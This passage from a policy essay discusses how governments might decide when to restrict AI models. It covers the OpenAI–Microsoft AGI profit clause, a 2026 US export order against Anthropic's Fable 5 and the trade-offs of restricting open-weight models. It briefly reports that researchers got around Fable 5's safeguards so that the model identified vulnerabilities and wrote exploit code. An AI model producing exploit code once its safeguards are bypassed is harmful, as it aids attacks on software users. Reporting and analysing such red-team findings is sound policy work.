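A threshold can also refer to an economic result instead of a test score. Under its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose certain rights to the company's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI publicly defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement used a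 financial test, which required systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion.

A test based on profits already earned would have been easy to check, but the result would have come very late. When the clause became public in December 2024, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. The word "ability" allowed an earlier decision, but only if someone forecast the profits.

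The companies then changed who would decide. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI alone could declare AGI (Fortune, 2025). From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. In April 2026, the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The companies may have had other commercial reasons, but with billions of dollars at stake and excellent access to the evidence, they chose a date and a cap over a test of economic capability.

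A profit test would be especially poor for open weights, because the developer may earn little from them. An open model could save its users $100 billion while adding almost nothing to the developer's profits. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research avoids this problem because it is based on progress instead of profit, but it too depends on an effect that has already begun. A results threshold would make more sense if a regulator applied it to earlier closed models. Once their sales or measured time savings passed a set level, the next open model of similar ability would go to review.

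### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The US government has already restricted models after release, though they were closed. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

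Lutnick justified the restrictions by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He offered little support for this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that his letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, even though it restricted citizens of every foreign country.

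The immediate cause seems to have been a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

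All of these stated reasons concern misuse. Misuse and strategic advantage overlap here, because better intelligence would strengthen a rival state, but none of the reasons involves lost jobs, market share or faster research. The episode is therefore a precedent for restricting a model quickly on slight evidence, but not for measuring advantage.

In their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. The answer would largely determine whether the order could achieve anything. The order worked only because Anthropic still had the weights. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so a government that wanted to restrict an open model would probably have to act before publication.

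### Acting too late and restricting too much

Waiting for better evidence becomes more harmful as progress speeds up. Toner concedes that the buffer may prove too short, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable. In October 2026, a wave of critical software vulnerabilities led Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to ask *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working", so this doesn't prove that openness was a mistake. But he was reconsidering after the weights were out and harm had begun to appear. A delay could be even more harmful when models accelerate research, because a rival that gains from a published model may use it to build the next one.

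Restricting models on the basis of weak proxies could create the advantage that a government fears. If a false alarm keeps an open model off the market, the few companies with comparable closed models can charge more and decide who gets access. Davidson and colleagues list exclusive access to powerful AI among the routes to a coup. Officials also gain power. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Model weights have no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* points out that even with uranium to control, nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

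The danger of concentrated power is a good reason to put an end date on any delay, so that a weak proxy can postpone a release for a few months but not indefinitely. A regulator could also limit reviews to models clearly stronger than every open model already available. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger by Raschka's scores, had been public for almost four weeks, so Ergo would not have qualified unless it was unusually good at some particular kind of work. Kimi would have qualified, but an American regulator could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing it.
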